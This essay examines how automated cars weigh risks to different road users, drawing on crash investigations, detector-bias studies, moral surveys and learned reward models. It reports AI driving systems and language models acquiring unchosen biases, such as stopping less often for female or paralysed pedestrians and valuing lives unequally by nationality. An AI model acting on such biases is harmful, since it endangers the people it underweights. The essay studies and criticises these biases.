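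Car size can act as a proxy for income. Suppose 60% of drivers on low incomes and 20% of drivers on high incomes have small cars, and the rest have large ones. A driving rule adds 5 crashes per million journeys for small cars and removes 5 for large ones. The poorer group then has on average 1 more crash per million journeys, and the richer group 3 fewer. The software doesn't use income data, so deleting that data would change nothing. Swapping a rich driver for a poor one in a simulation wouldn't reveal the disparity either, because the software treats them alike if they drive the same car, so an inspector has to compare crash rates for the two income groups.

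When the automated car shifts within its lane to give a truck more room, every extra centimetre comes from the side of the small car's owner. Leaving a longer gap behind heavy vehicles takes nothing from her as long as the gap behind her own car stays the same. At 90 km/h, an extra half-second adds 12.5 metres to the gap and delays the people in the automated car by half a second. She can still object that she doesn't share the improvement, and the manufacturer can answer that by lengthening the gap behind every car.

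The lane position is much harder to justify to the small car's driver, because the automated car moves closer to whoever creates less of the danger. Goodall suggests that the public might accept this if the manufacturer disclosed how the software divides risk and gave a coherent justification for it. Disclosure would let the small car's driver object, but it wouldn't justify the added risk to her. A large reduction in deaths might justify it, if small-car drivers were still safer than before automated cars arrived. Otherwise the automated car should stay in the middle of its lane, or drop back so that it is beside neither vehicle.

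The ban on personal characteristics in section 1e does little to help her, because the type of car someone drives isn't a trait of the person, and a shift of 30 centimetres in ordinary traffic is hardly a choice between one life and another. Lütge and colleagues interpret the right to equality and non-discrimination more broadly, as requiring vehicles to operate without unfair bias and everyone in society to have access to the benefits.

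### A fair innings

Of all personal characteristics, age has the best case for counting. Goodall suggests that a car's measure of safety could start from the estimates used in medicine to value lives and choose organ recipients, and many people would give a scarce organ to the younger of two patients. John Harris set out the main argument for favouring the younger patient in *The Value of Life* (1985), and the health economist Alan Williams developed it in *Intergenerational Equity* (1997). The argument is that everyone is entitled to a fair innings, a normal span of life of perhaps 70 years, so if only one of two people can live, it is fairer to save the one who has had less of that span. A 20-year-old would therefore be saved before a 75-year-old, who has already had a full innings.

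The fair innings argument differs from counting the years that people have left. Suppose a collision gives a 20-year-old driver a 10% chance of dying and a 70-year-old driver a 30% chance, in line with Evans's ratio. A car that minimises deaths hits the younger driver. If he has 60 years left and the older driver has 15, hitting him loses 6 expected years of life and hitting the older driver loses 4.5, so a car that counts years hits the older driver. If the younger driver had an illness that left him only 5 years, a car that counts years would hit him instead. The fair innings argument would still favour him, because he has had only 20 years. But a car that weighted deaths by this argument would spare him only if it gave his death more than three times the weight of the older driver's.

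The strongest argument for a rule that favours the young is that it could treat everybody alike over a whole lifetime, with more protection early on and less later. This is a reply to the charge of discrimination, because the young grow old, whereas a rule that favours men disadvantages the same women all their lives. It is also a reply to an older driver who objects, since she had her extra protection when she was young.

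But that answer doesn't yet hold for automated cars. A woman who is 70 when the rule begins had no such protection at 20, because there were no automated cars then. The rule only disadvantages her, and about 50 years would have to pass before every 70-year-old had also been protected at 20.

Harris raised another objection, which he called the anti-ageist argument. He argued that everyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the same thing, the rest of their life, and that nobody knows how long that will be. On this view, a person's life doesn't become less valuable to them as they age. Someone who favors giving priority to the young can accept this and still say that the 20-year-old has a stronger claim to go on living than an older person who also wants to.

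It is harder to justify measuring an innings only in years. A man of 70 who has spent decades in pain or poverty may have had less of a life than a healthy and prosperous woman of 45. If fairness means making up for what people have missed, the car ought to consider their health and income as well. It ought to consider sex too. In *A "Fair Innings" Between the Sexes* (2005), Aki Tsuchiya and Williams asked whether men are treated inequitably, given that they die younger on average. The argument for considering age is therefore also an argument for considering the other characteristics on the forbidden list. Considering only age keeps the rule simple, but it abandons the principle of making up for what people have missed, which was the reason for considering age.

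The comparison with medicine is also weaker than it looks. Two patients who need the same liver are both already dying, and neither owns the liver. A surgeon who gives it to the younger one lets the other die of a disease. By contrast, a car that steers towards a 70-year-old on a crossing kills someone who had a right to be there.

The argument is most persuasive as a tie-breaker, when a child and an old man face the same danger and the car can spare only one. Sparing the child causes no additional deaths, and the Moral Machine survey found that many people would do it. The German and European rules forbid even this. The benefit is that no old person has to share the street with cars that rank his life below his neighbour's, and nobody has to build a car that guesses people's ages to decide whom to hit. Most of the protection that a rule favouring the young could provide is available without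 it, because a car that drives slowly past a school protects children without shifting the danger to older people.

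## Reliability: whether a machine can tell who will be harmed

A car that guesses people's ages will sometimes guess wrong, and it can also misjudge simpler things, such as whether the object ahead is a person. Critics of recipient-dependent designs object that a car can't give an injury the right weight if it doesn't know who would suffer it. The objection is sound, but a car that gives everyone's injuries equal weight would also need to get most of the same things right.

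| What the car must get right | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| That the object is a person | Needed | Needed |
| How many people there are | Needed | Needed |
| What kind of road user each one is | Needed for severity | Needed for severity and weight |
| What each manoeuvre would do to them | Needed | Needed |
| Whether anyone is at fault | Not needed | Needed for a responsibility discount |

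Misclassifying a road user does more damage when harm to some kinds of road user is weighted more heavily than harm to others. If a car classifies a pedestrian as an occupied vehicle, it underestimates her injury because it calculates as if a metal frame surrounded her. If the design also gives pedestrians extra weight, the car doesn't apply that weight to her.

A rule that gives everyone's harm equal weight needs every item on the list except fault, which is probably the hardest to judge. Suppose 100 cyclists end up in front of automated cars, and 20 of them were reckless. Software that recognises 90% of the reckless cyclists and misclassifies 10% of the others as reckless would discount the injuries of 18 reckless cyclists and 8 innocent ones, so nearly a third of the people it penalised would have done nothing wrong. A car can easily distinguish its passengers from people outside, so a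 rule that favours either group is more reliable than one that depends on blame, though that doesn't make it fairer.

Research on ethical machines has mostly avoided this problem. Dennis and Fisher noted in 2018 that the case studies for GenEth, ETHAN and the "ethical governor" either used very simple methods to interpret the evidence or supplied the facts in advance. The ethical governor is a program meant to keep autonomous weapons within the laws of war, and its designers called accurate identification of targets "a major assumption" of their research.

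### When the car is only fairly sure

The cyclist example has so far assumed that the car identifies the cyclist with certainty. Suppose instead that the car estimates a probability *q* that the object in its lane is a person, and that hitting anything else would hurt nobody outside the car. The passenger's danger is the same whatever the object is. Braking then scores 1 + 10*q* and steering into the barrier scores 8 + *q*. Steering has the lower score, and the car chooses it, only if *q* is above 7/9, about 0.78.

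If harm to people outside counts double, braking scores 1 + 20*q* and steering scores 8 + 2*q*. The car steers if *q* is above 7/18, about 0.39.

| *q* | Brake, equal weights | Steer, equal weights | Brake, outside harm doubled | Steer, outside harm doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 8.3 | 7 | 8.6 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 8.6 | 13 | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8.9 | 19 | 9.8 |

The probability multiplies the cyclist's danger just as a weight does. If a detector typically reports 0.9 for adults and 0.6 for children, then even with equal weights the car steers into the barrier to spare an adult but brakes and endangers a child. Since 0.6 is two-thirds of 0.9, the detector has the same effect as cutting the weight given to children by a third. Nobody chose that cut, and the German and European bans on weighting people by personal characteristics may not cover it, because the software contains no weight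 for age.

Uncertainty about whether someone is there also adds to any discount for fault. With a *q* of 0.9, the car brakes once the cyclist's responsibility discount exceeds about 0.14, instead of 0.22.

A detector can be accurate, as a manufacturer might argue, and still leave some people less protected than others. Perhaps six out of ten small, dark shapes at the roadside are children and the other four are bins, so 0.6 is the correct probability, and a car that used a higher one would injure passengers to avoid hitting bins. Using 0.6 may be the best the car can do with the evidence it has, but each of the six children still gets less protection than an adult in the same danger. An inspector who swaps two people's figures in a simulation won't notice this, because the figures already include the detector's uncertainty.

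### Tempe and San Francisco

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the board's finding that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

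The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the system changed its classification of her several times. *Blind Spot*, a short account of the crash, says the system restarted its tracking with each new label, so it didn't recognise that she was moving into the car's path. About 1.5 seconds before the impact, it planned to swerve around what it had classified as a stationary obstacle. It then identified a moving bicycle and dropped the plan. Uber had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow gradually. The safety driver was watching a video.

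Smart Cities Dive attributes the failure partly to her crossing away from a crosswalk, which the system wasn't programmed to handle. Software that isn't designed for jaywalkers protects them less, whatever their reason for being in the road, even if nobody at Uber decided that their injuries matter less.

The car could have avoided hitting her without knowing who or what she was, or how to weigh harm to her. Slowing down for any large object moving towards its lane would have been enough. At 40 mph, a car covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, and can stop in about 23 metres by braking at 7 metres per second squared. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

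In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise paused its operations across the country, as techyes (2023) reported. After a collision, a car may need to pull over to clear the lane, but moving at all is dangerous if someone is caught against it or under it. The software therefore has to detect where people are after the impact as well as before, and adjusting how much each person's safety counts can't make up for failing to do so. Even a car that puts its passenger first should stay where it is in such a case, because dragging a pedestrian does nothing for the passenger.

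### Whom the detectors miss

Uneven errors are best documented for children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that the leading detectors of the time were clearly worse at detecting them. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images with 19,524 labelled adults and 591 labelled children. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. At night they missed 63.2% of the children and 37.7% of the adults, though only about 70 of the children appeared in night-time images. Li and colleagues suggest the gap is partly because children are smaller and so take up fewer pixels.

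If a car ignored everyone its detector missed, these averages would give children about 74% of an adult's weight. A more accurate detector doesn't necessarily treat children and adults more equally. Faster RCNN missed only 5.2% of adults but 26.1% of children, which would give children about 78% of an adult's weight.

These error rates are out of date, because the detectors are several years old. They also come from single images, while a car scans the road many times a second and may have radar and laser sensors as well as cameras. If errors were independent from one image to the next, five images at the average error rates would leave only 1.6% of children and 0.08% of adults undetected. But a small child who is hard to see in one image is usually hard to see in the next, so the real improvement would be smaller.

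The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, cite earlier work that found detectors 2.8% less precise for darker-skinned people in poor light. Li and colleagues, who had labels for 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, found almost equal average miss rates of 30.2% and 29.7%. The only significant differences were in three of their eight detectors, which missed light-skinned people more often. The detectors missed women and men equally often by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men.

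Khoshkdahan and colleagues used a much larger set of 194,909 pedestrians, photographed in 31 European cities. They also tested eight detectors, including three versions of a newer one, YOLOv12, and sorted people by posture and visibility instead of by age or skin tone. At a moderate confidence threshold, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average. They missed people seen from the side 3 percentage points more often than people facing the car, and people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it. Hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by about 21 points on average, so a detector is more likely to miss someone stepping out from behind a parked car.

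The threshold makes an even larger difference. A detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and the system discards every detection that scores below a chosen threshold. One version of YOLOv12 missed 5.9% of pedestrians with no threshold and 62% with a threshold of 0.75, while the most accurate detector, Cascade R-CNN, went from 1.2% to 10.8%. If we treat the score as *q*, a person scored at 0.7 counts as seven-tenths of a person in the calculation above, but a threshold of 0.75 would exclude her from it entirely.

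### Reflective strips and driving by language model

Clothing can matter as much as light. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2025), Kidd and Spivey of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, drove three small SUVs towards a mannequin that crossed the road in the dark. They were testing emergency braking in cars with human drivers, not driverless cars. At 40 km/h, the cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The Subaru hit it in 2% of its trials, the Honda in 84% and the Mazda in 88%.

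The Honda and the Mazda never slowed down when the mannequin wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, though both slowed in some trials when it wore plain black. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken up the human outline that the software uses to recognize pedestrians. Wearing the strips is a sensible precaution because they make people more visible to human drivers. But like the motorcyclist with the helmet, a pedestrian who takes this precaution may get less protection because of it. This unfairness doesn't come from an ethical theory, and it would remain even if everyone's harm were weighted equally.

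Three cars are too few to represent the market, and these systems are improving. The American motoring association AAA found that the systems it tested avoided none of the night-time impacts in 2019 and 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. Even in the 2025 tests, high-visibility clothing improved avoidance in some cases but prevented detection entirely in others.

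A system can also detect a pedestrian correctly and then treat her differently because of who she is. Some researchers want large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, to make driving decisions. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, prepared 3,157 written descriptions of real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross. They added personal details about the pedestrian and changed nothing else.

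Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped in 92% of scenes when the description didn't mention gender and in 61% when the pedestrian was female. It stopped for only 10% of pedestrians described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians, compared with at least 99.6% for every other disability label. GPT-4o, a much larger model, nearly always stopped, with only tiny differences between groups, such as half a percentage point between religions.

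Yoldas and colleagues also tested models that take photographs as input. Even in scenes where a model had itself judged that the pedestrian wanted to cross and the car needed to stop, the typical rate at which it chose to stop ranged from 1% to 30% across models. One model, Qwen-2.5-VL, stopped for 7% of the people it classed as fair-skinned and for none of those it classed as very dark-skinned. A model that stops this rarely isn't fit to drive, so its biases are weak evidence about a working system.

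The written test is more informative, because only the description of the person changed. It shows that a model can acquire something like a weight for disability or gender that its designers didn't choose and engineers can't look up. The models were mostly small, though, and the test involved no moving cars. Removing personal details before the model decides would help in most cases, since on average the models stopped more often without them. But somebody has to check that the details are gone, because the model that wrote the descriptions mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times, although nobody had asked it to.

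### What robotaxis have done on the road

A company's crash record tests its sensors, predictions and rules together. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, publishes its own. In September 2026, Waymo extended the figures to the end of June, by which time its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes that injured anyone with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance:

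| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The expected figures come from police records in the cities where Waymo operates. Waymo adjusts them for the areas its cars drive in most and raises them to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Both columns count crashes regardless of fault.

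Waymo produced these numbers and has a stake in them, but it based the Waymo column on crash reports that federal rules require, used peer-reviewed methods, and released the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it doesn't show that Waymo meets the British standard of a careful and competent driver. The cars also travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

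Even allowing generously for these limits, the record is strong evidence that driverless cars can cope with people on foot or on bicycles. It also counts against the idea that these cars get safer by shifting danger onto people without a vehicle around them, because injury crashes involving those people fell by more than rear-end crashes did.

But the figures can't show whether all kinds of pedestrians have benefited equally. Suppose one in ten of the 93 expected pedestrian crashes would involve a child. If Waymo prevented 93% of those, we would expect 0.7 to remain, and if it prevented 80%, 1.9. That difference of about one crash in 271 million miles is far too small to detect. For now, tests on images and mannequins are a better way to look for such gaps, although they are less realistic.

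### The house that would not evacuate

Even a machine with perfect information can do the wrong thing if its rule is faulty. Dennis and Fisher gave an example from their own research in 2024. It is dark, there is a fire, and a smart home can switch on the lights and tell people to evacuate.

The software followed the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. Among other things, the principle requires that the good consequences outweigh the bad and that no bad consequence is the means to a good one. The programmers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

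Switching on the lights and evacuating would therefore have been worth 9. But people needed the lights on to see their way out. Having the lights on was a bad consequence, though a trivial one, and also the means to everyone's safety, so the principle forbade it and the house left its occupants in the fire.

The principle would have forbidden the lights however small the harm, even if they had been worth −0.001 and the occupants' safety a million. A machine using a weighted sum would have evacuated the house, which is a point in favour of designs that let a large benefit outweigh a small harm.

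The team that built the system couldn't agree on how to fix the model. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a side effect of the lights, so that the lights themselves no longer count as bad. An engineer could easily make the same mistake with a car. If she gives hard braking a small negative value because it is uncomfortable, and the software follows the same principle, the car may not brake hard to save a child in the road, because hard braking would be a bad means. She should assign the negative value to the passenger's discomfort instead of the braking.

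Each line of the smart-home model looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it without noticing the result. A proof that the software followed its principle wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the software did follow it. Dennis and Fisher therefore also recommend checking whether the machine does the right thing in a particular situation. For the smart home, this meant checking whether it always evacuates people in a fire, day or night.

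### Coarse categories, margins and checks

Defenders of unequal weights can reply that a careful design avoids most of these errors. It could use only a few broad categories, such as people in the car, people in other vehicles and people without a vehicle. If pedestrians and cyclists have the same weight, the weight won't change when the system keeps reclassifying someone from one to the other. The system should also keep track of an object's movement whenever its label changes, which Uber's system failed to do. Broad categories don't account for who is at fault, but a car shouldn't use fault if it can't determine it reliably.

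The car could also leave a margin for doubt by treating anything that might be a person as a person. In an emergency, this can raise the expected danger. Suppose the car does so whenever *q* is at least 0.3. At exactly 0.3 it steers into the barrier, so the expected danger is 8.3 points instead of 4, and nearly all of it falls on the passenger. Seven times out of ten, she faces that danger to avoid something that isn't a person, such as a plastic bag. Counting a 0.3 as a 1 has the same effect as multiplying the weight of people outside by 3.3, so a large margin also puts them first.

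A margin has a much smaller downside if the car applies it earlier, by slowing down. Driving 200 metres past parked cars at 30 km/h instead of 50 km/h takes about 10 seconds longer, but it gives the detector more time to identify whoever is there and makes any collision less severe.

Formal checks can prove that the software never uses age, or that changing a label from "cyclist" to "unknown" never makes the car less careful. But they can't prove that a camera will recognize a child at dusk, and neither can the proofs about the consequence engine.

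None of these measures makes the detector's errors equal. A designer could try to compensate by raising children's scores, but the car would first have to recognise them as children, which is hardest for those it is likely to miss. Extra weight can make up for a score of 0.6, but it can't help somebody the system has discarded, whose score stays at zero whatever the weight.

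## Who should set the weights

Even if a car recognises everyone around it, somebody has to decide how much the risk to each person counts. Several research groups want to ask the public and turn the answers into weights. But the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question and on whose place people imagine themselves in.

### Forced choices

The largest survey is the Moral Machine experiment, which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors to a website saw a car that was bound to kill somebody and chose between two outcomes. They made almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, according to *Autonome Fahrzeuge und moralische Dilemmas*, a German dissertation (Mayer, 2022). They most strongly preferred to spare people over animals, younger people over older ones, and larger groups over smaller ones. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel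 and Uhl, 2022) points out that they only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers.

The survey strongly supports a distinction by age, which German and European rules forbid, but provides little evidence on whether to favor passengers or people outside the vehicle. Its respondents were volunteers, so they don't represent any country's population.

A more serious problem is that the visitors could not ask for equal treatment. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) added that option, and most people chose it over having the car decide by personal characteristics. A forced choice can hide this preference. Suppose 70% of people want the car to ignore age, 25% want it to spare the younger person and 5% the older. If the survey allows only the last two answers and the 70% split evenly between them, 60% of the answers will favor the younger person.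 A designer who saw only that result would give age a weight, even though most people want the car to ignore it.

"Equal treatment" can mean choosing at random or comparing only the chances and severity of injury, but either way it rules out giving extra weight to the young.

### Judging as a passenger or as a pedestrian

In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) tested whether people judge differently when they imagine being one of the victims. Their first four experiments had 1,390 participants. Two used mainly students, and the other two repeated the tests with members of an online panel. The researchers randomly assigned each participant the role of passenger, pedestrian or observer. Participants then saw sketches of a car that could either hit an obstacle and kill everyone aboard, or hit and kill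 whoever was on the road. They had 15 seconds to choose between the two outcomes.

In two experiments, people considered whether to sacrifice a single passenger to save one, two, five or ten pedestrians. Those who imagined being a pedestrian were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, those who imagined being the passenger were the least willing, and observers were in between. All three groups became more willing as the number of pedestrians rose. Most people in the passenger's role would give up their own life for two or more pedestrians.

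In the other two experiments, participants chose between saving one pedestrian and saving one to ten passengers. When there was only one passenger, most participants spared the pedestrian, except for those in the passenger's role in the panel experiment. As the number of passengers grew, participants in every role, including the pedestrian's, became more inclined to save the passengers. Their views are less strict than the German ethics commission's rule that people who create traffic risks may not sacrifice uninvolved people.

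People might have offered their lives only to look generous. In a further experiment that Mayer describes, researchers tested this by hiding individual answers. Participants imagined being a pedestrian whose death would save five passengers. Some read two statements, that the car should protect them and sacrifice the five, and that they were born in November or December. They reported only whether they agreed with both or neither, or with just one. If a sixth of people have birthdays in those months and 40% want protection, about 57% will answer "both or neither" (0.4 × 1/6 + 0.6 × 5/6). The researchers can calculate the 40% from the group's 57% without learning what any individual wants.

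By this method, 40.1% wanted the car to protect them, compared with 41.0% of those who were asked directly. So about 60% would accept their own death to save five others, and they seem to have meant it, though they might feel differently in front of a real car.

These experiments show why it is hard to set a weight from a survey. When one life is at stake on each side, the result depends on what share of respondents see themselves as pedestrians. Suppose 80% of those who see themselves as pedestrians would sacrifice the passenger, and 40% of those who see themselves as passengers would. A sample with three pedestrians for every passenger gives 70% for sacrificing the passenger, while one with the opposite mix gives 50%, even though nobody's moral view has changed. The agreement about saving five people instead of one is much better evidence, because the people who would die under that rule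 also tend to support it.

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports, from seven studies with more than ten thousand decisions, that asking people to answer as neutral observers doesn't necessarily remove the bias. It also reports that people who decided quickly leaned towards sacrificing the passenger, while those who could deliberate leaned towards saving the greater number. Since programmers have months to settle a car's rule, they have more reason to trust the slower answers.

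### Thirty centimetres instead of a death

In ordinary traffic, a car mostly shifts small risks between people, and Krügel and Uhl built their survey around this. Each participant saw one picture of an automated car between two other road users and could move the car sideways in 99 steps. An accident was very unlikely, but moving closer to one road user made a collision on that side more likely. The middle of the lane was the safest position overall. Any collision would kill everyone involved.

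On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it. Each time the ratio of occupants rose by one, for instance from two against one to three against one, they moved it about two steps farther. They did much the same when they imagined sitting in the automated car, although leaving the middle raised their own chance of dying. In a follow-up, 50 of 57 people correctly picked the middle as the safest position for themselves, so the participants had probably understood this risk.

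Someone who only counted deaths would move the car less far from the middle when it carried a passenger. With five people on one side and one on the other, an empty automated car risks five deaths or one, a ratio of 5. With a passenger, it risks six or two, a ratio of 3. If the chance of a collision falls exponentially with distance, the car with a passenger should move only about two-thirds as far. Participants made no significant distinction between the two cases, which suggests they went by a rough sense of the numbers.

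Participants gave cyclists slightly more room. With one cyclist on the right and one car occupant on the left, the difference was only marginal (p = 0.088). It became significant when the car on the left held four or five people, because participants were less willing to move towards a lone cyclist than towards a lone driver. Every collision was fatal for everyone, so the cyclist's lack of protection can't explain this. Participants gave a small weight to who was harmed, separate from how severe the harm was. Krügel and Uhl suggest this could be justified because cyclists impose less risk on others.

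The results weaken the claim, based largely on surveys about certain death, that buyers will insist on cars that put them first. They don't refute it, because the participants weren't buying cars. Krügel and Uhl also started with a representative sample of 4,104 people in Germany but kept only the 1,807 who answered two control questions correctly, and this smaller group may be unusually attentive.

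Krügel and Uhl propose that an algorithm trained on the judgements of a representative sample could help build consensus. But the average of people's judgements can be a position that none of them supports. If half the public wanted the car 10 steps to the left and half wanted it 10 steps to the right, the average would put it in the middle.

### From choices to numbers

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, went further and estimated a full set of weights. An ethical goal function is a formula that scores each option on several moral attributes. Theirs has six:

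- physical harm
- psychological harm
- the harmed person's responsibility for the danger
- how much of their life that person has already lived
- whether the car breaks the law
- environmental harm

The researchers recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, 78% of them students, and analysed the answers of 87. Each person made 24 choices. For each one, they read descriptions of two actions a car could take, then chose one of them or chose for the car to do nothing.

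The researchers turned the choices into weights with a multinomial logit model. It gives every level of every attribute a number and adds these up to a score for each option. It then assumes that the bigger the gap between two scores, the more often people choose the better option. Between two options, the predicted share for the better one is:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. A computer searches for the numbers that make the participants' actual choices most probable.

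In the life-threatening scenarios, harming someone with no responsibility for the danger scored 1.90 lower than harming someone fully responsible. If two options differ only in this, the model predicts that 87% would choose to harm the responsible person. When the worst physical outcome was a minor injury, the difference was 0.72, which gives 67%.

The goal function puts a rule in front of these scores. If one option threatens serious injury or death and the other at most a minor injury, the car takes the milder one. But serious injury and death belong to the same group, so the rule doesn't separate them, and the scores decide. Severe injury has a value of 0.455 and death a value of −0.697, a gap of about 1.15. Several other attributes have larger gaps than that, with alarming results:

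| The model favours | Over | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a person fully responsible for the danger | Severely injuring a person with no responsibility | 68% |
| Killing a person at the end of life | Severely injuring a person partway through life | 65% |
| Killing someone lawfully | Severely injuring someone through a severe breach of traffic law | 67% |

Some participants did think this way. They explained, for example, that they would rather let a person over 80 die than leave a child with lifelong trauma. But others doubted that people who are more to blame should suffer worse injuries, and 21% said legality should never count.

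The individual numbers are also unreliable. Many were so closely correlated that Gros and colleagues dropped or merged several before testing how well the model predicted choices. The values for age don't follow the fair innings argument, since harming a child scored slightly better than harming someone partway through life. A manufacturer that used these numbers would be adopting chance results from a small dataset as well as the students' moral views.

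The simplified model predicted 63.8% of choices between two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement between participants was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gros and colleagues take this to reflect real moral disagreement, which is plausible, and they present the work as a proof of concept. But a single formula would still often contradict the people whose judgments it was based on.

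The function distinguishes people by age and responsibility, but has no separate attribute for passengers. Harm to the car's occupants was among the things participants most often wanted to add. Adding it would raise the question of whom to ask, because only 8% of this sample relied mainly on a car, while 36% cycled and 19% walked.

### Nine questions about two people

Geisslinger used a survey to set three coefficients in the Munich planner: the Bayes term for average risk, the equality term for differences in risk, and the maximin term for the worst possible injury. He analysed answers from 247 participants, who each answered nine questions comparing two options. Every option showed two people, each with a probability of harm and a severity between 0 and 1. The questions did not mention cars or give anyone a role.

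In the example question, option A gives one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the other safe. Option B gives the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1, the worst possible.

| Term | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Equality | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Maximin | 0.6 | 1 |

Average risk is the same, so anyone who chooses A must care more about avoiding the worst injury than about spreading risk evenly. Each answer rules out some combinations of coefficients, and after nine answers a computer picks the combination that fits best. For 80.6% of participants, some combination fit every answer, compared with about 7% for random answers. On average, the Bayes term got 53.5% of the weight, the maximin term 34.7% and the equality term 11.7%.

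Those averages avoid levelling down, because the equality coefficient is only about a fifth of the Bayes coefficient.

However, the averages also change how the planner treats a cyclist who swerves into the lane. Geisslinger didn't ask about such a cyclist; the questions were about two strangers with no roles. With equal coefficients, the car brakes and endangers the cyclist only if the cyclist's responsibility is above 0.67. With the survey's averages, that threshold falls by about half, to 0.32.

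About 80% of the participants were men, and most were German. Geisslinger had advertised the survey on LinkedIn and in a journal article, and he acknowledges the bias. A larger and more balanced sample would correct it, but participants would still need to see how their answers would affect the cyclist and have a chance to change them.

### Training a car on human feedback

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that a car learn its ethics much as chatbots learn which replies people like. When braking can't prevent a collision, the driving program has to choose whether to stay in lane, swerve left or swerve right. To train it, human raters compare two actions and say which is more ethical. A reward model learns to predict their answers, using the same curve as the logit formula above, and the driving program then learns by trial and error to earn high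 rewards.

Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios and marked the "utilitarian" answer in each. With human feedback, the program gave that answer in 42.5% of the test scenarios, while its accuracy without feedback peaked at 90.3%. The researchers conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice instead of minimising casualties, and that the program faithfully learned this preference from them.

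The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. There were only two raters, as the paper stresses. The program trained on their feedback never swerved left, although that was the right answer in half of the scenarios. This looks more like a training failure than a moral lesson, because a taste for heroism or a reluctance to intervene would hardly make people object to swerving left but not right. A program that always swerved left would have done better, at 50%.

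The "utilitarian" standard has its own flaw, because it counts only pedestrian deaths. The program receives the number of passengers as an input, but their deaths don't affect which answer is correct. The only distinction the standard makes between the people harmed is that passengers in effect have a weight of zero, so sacrificing them to spare a pedestrian would count as a success.

Even with better feedback from thousands of raters, a reward model would be harder to inspect than weights set by survey methods. It spreads its preferences over thousands of learned numbers, so an inspector has to test it case by case instead of looking up a coefficient, as one can with the Munich planner.

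### Weights that nobody chose

Language models can acquire preferences between lives without any survey. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries. From the answers, they estimated a utility for each outcome and calculated how many lives in one group the model treated as equal to one life in another. For GPT-4o (2024), one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, a ratio that probably nobody at OpenAI wanted.

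Takemoto (2024) put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*. Their answers broadly matched the human preference for saving people over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to be more uncompromising. If 60% of people would spare one group, a model might spare it nearly every time, turning a slight public preference into something close to a precedence order. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) repeated the test with 52 models in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. Larger open models gave answers closer to people's, but newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones.

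These answers may not reveal much. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that models' answers to questions about values were highly unstable when the format changed. Forced choices also have the same flaw with models as with people. A model that is nearly indifferent between two nationalities must still name one, and after enough questions a small but consistent preference can look like a firm ranking.

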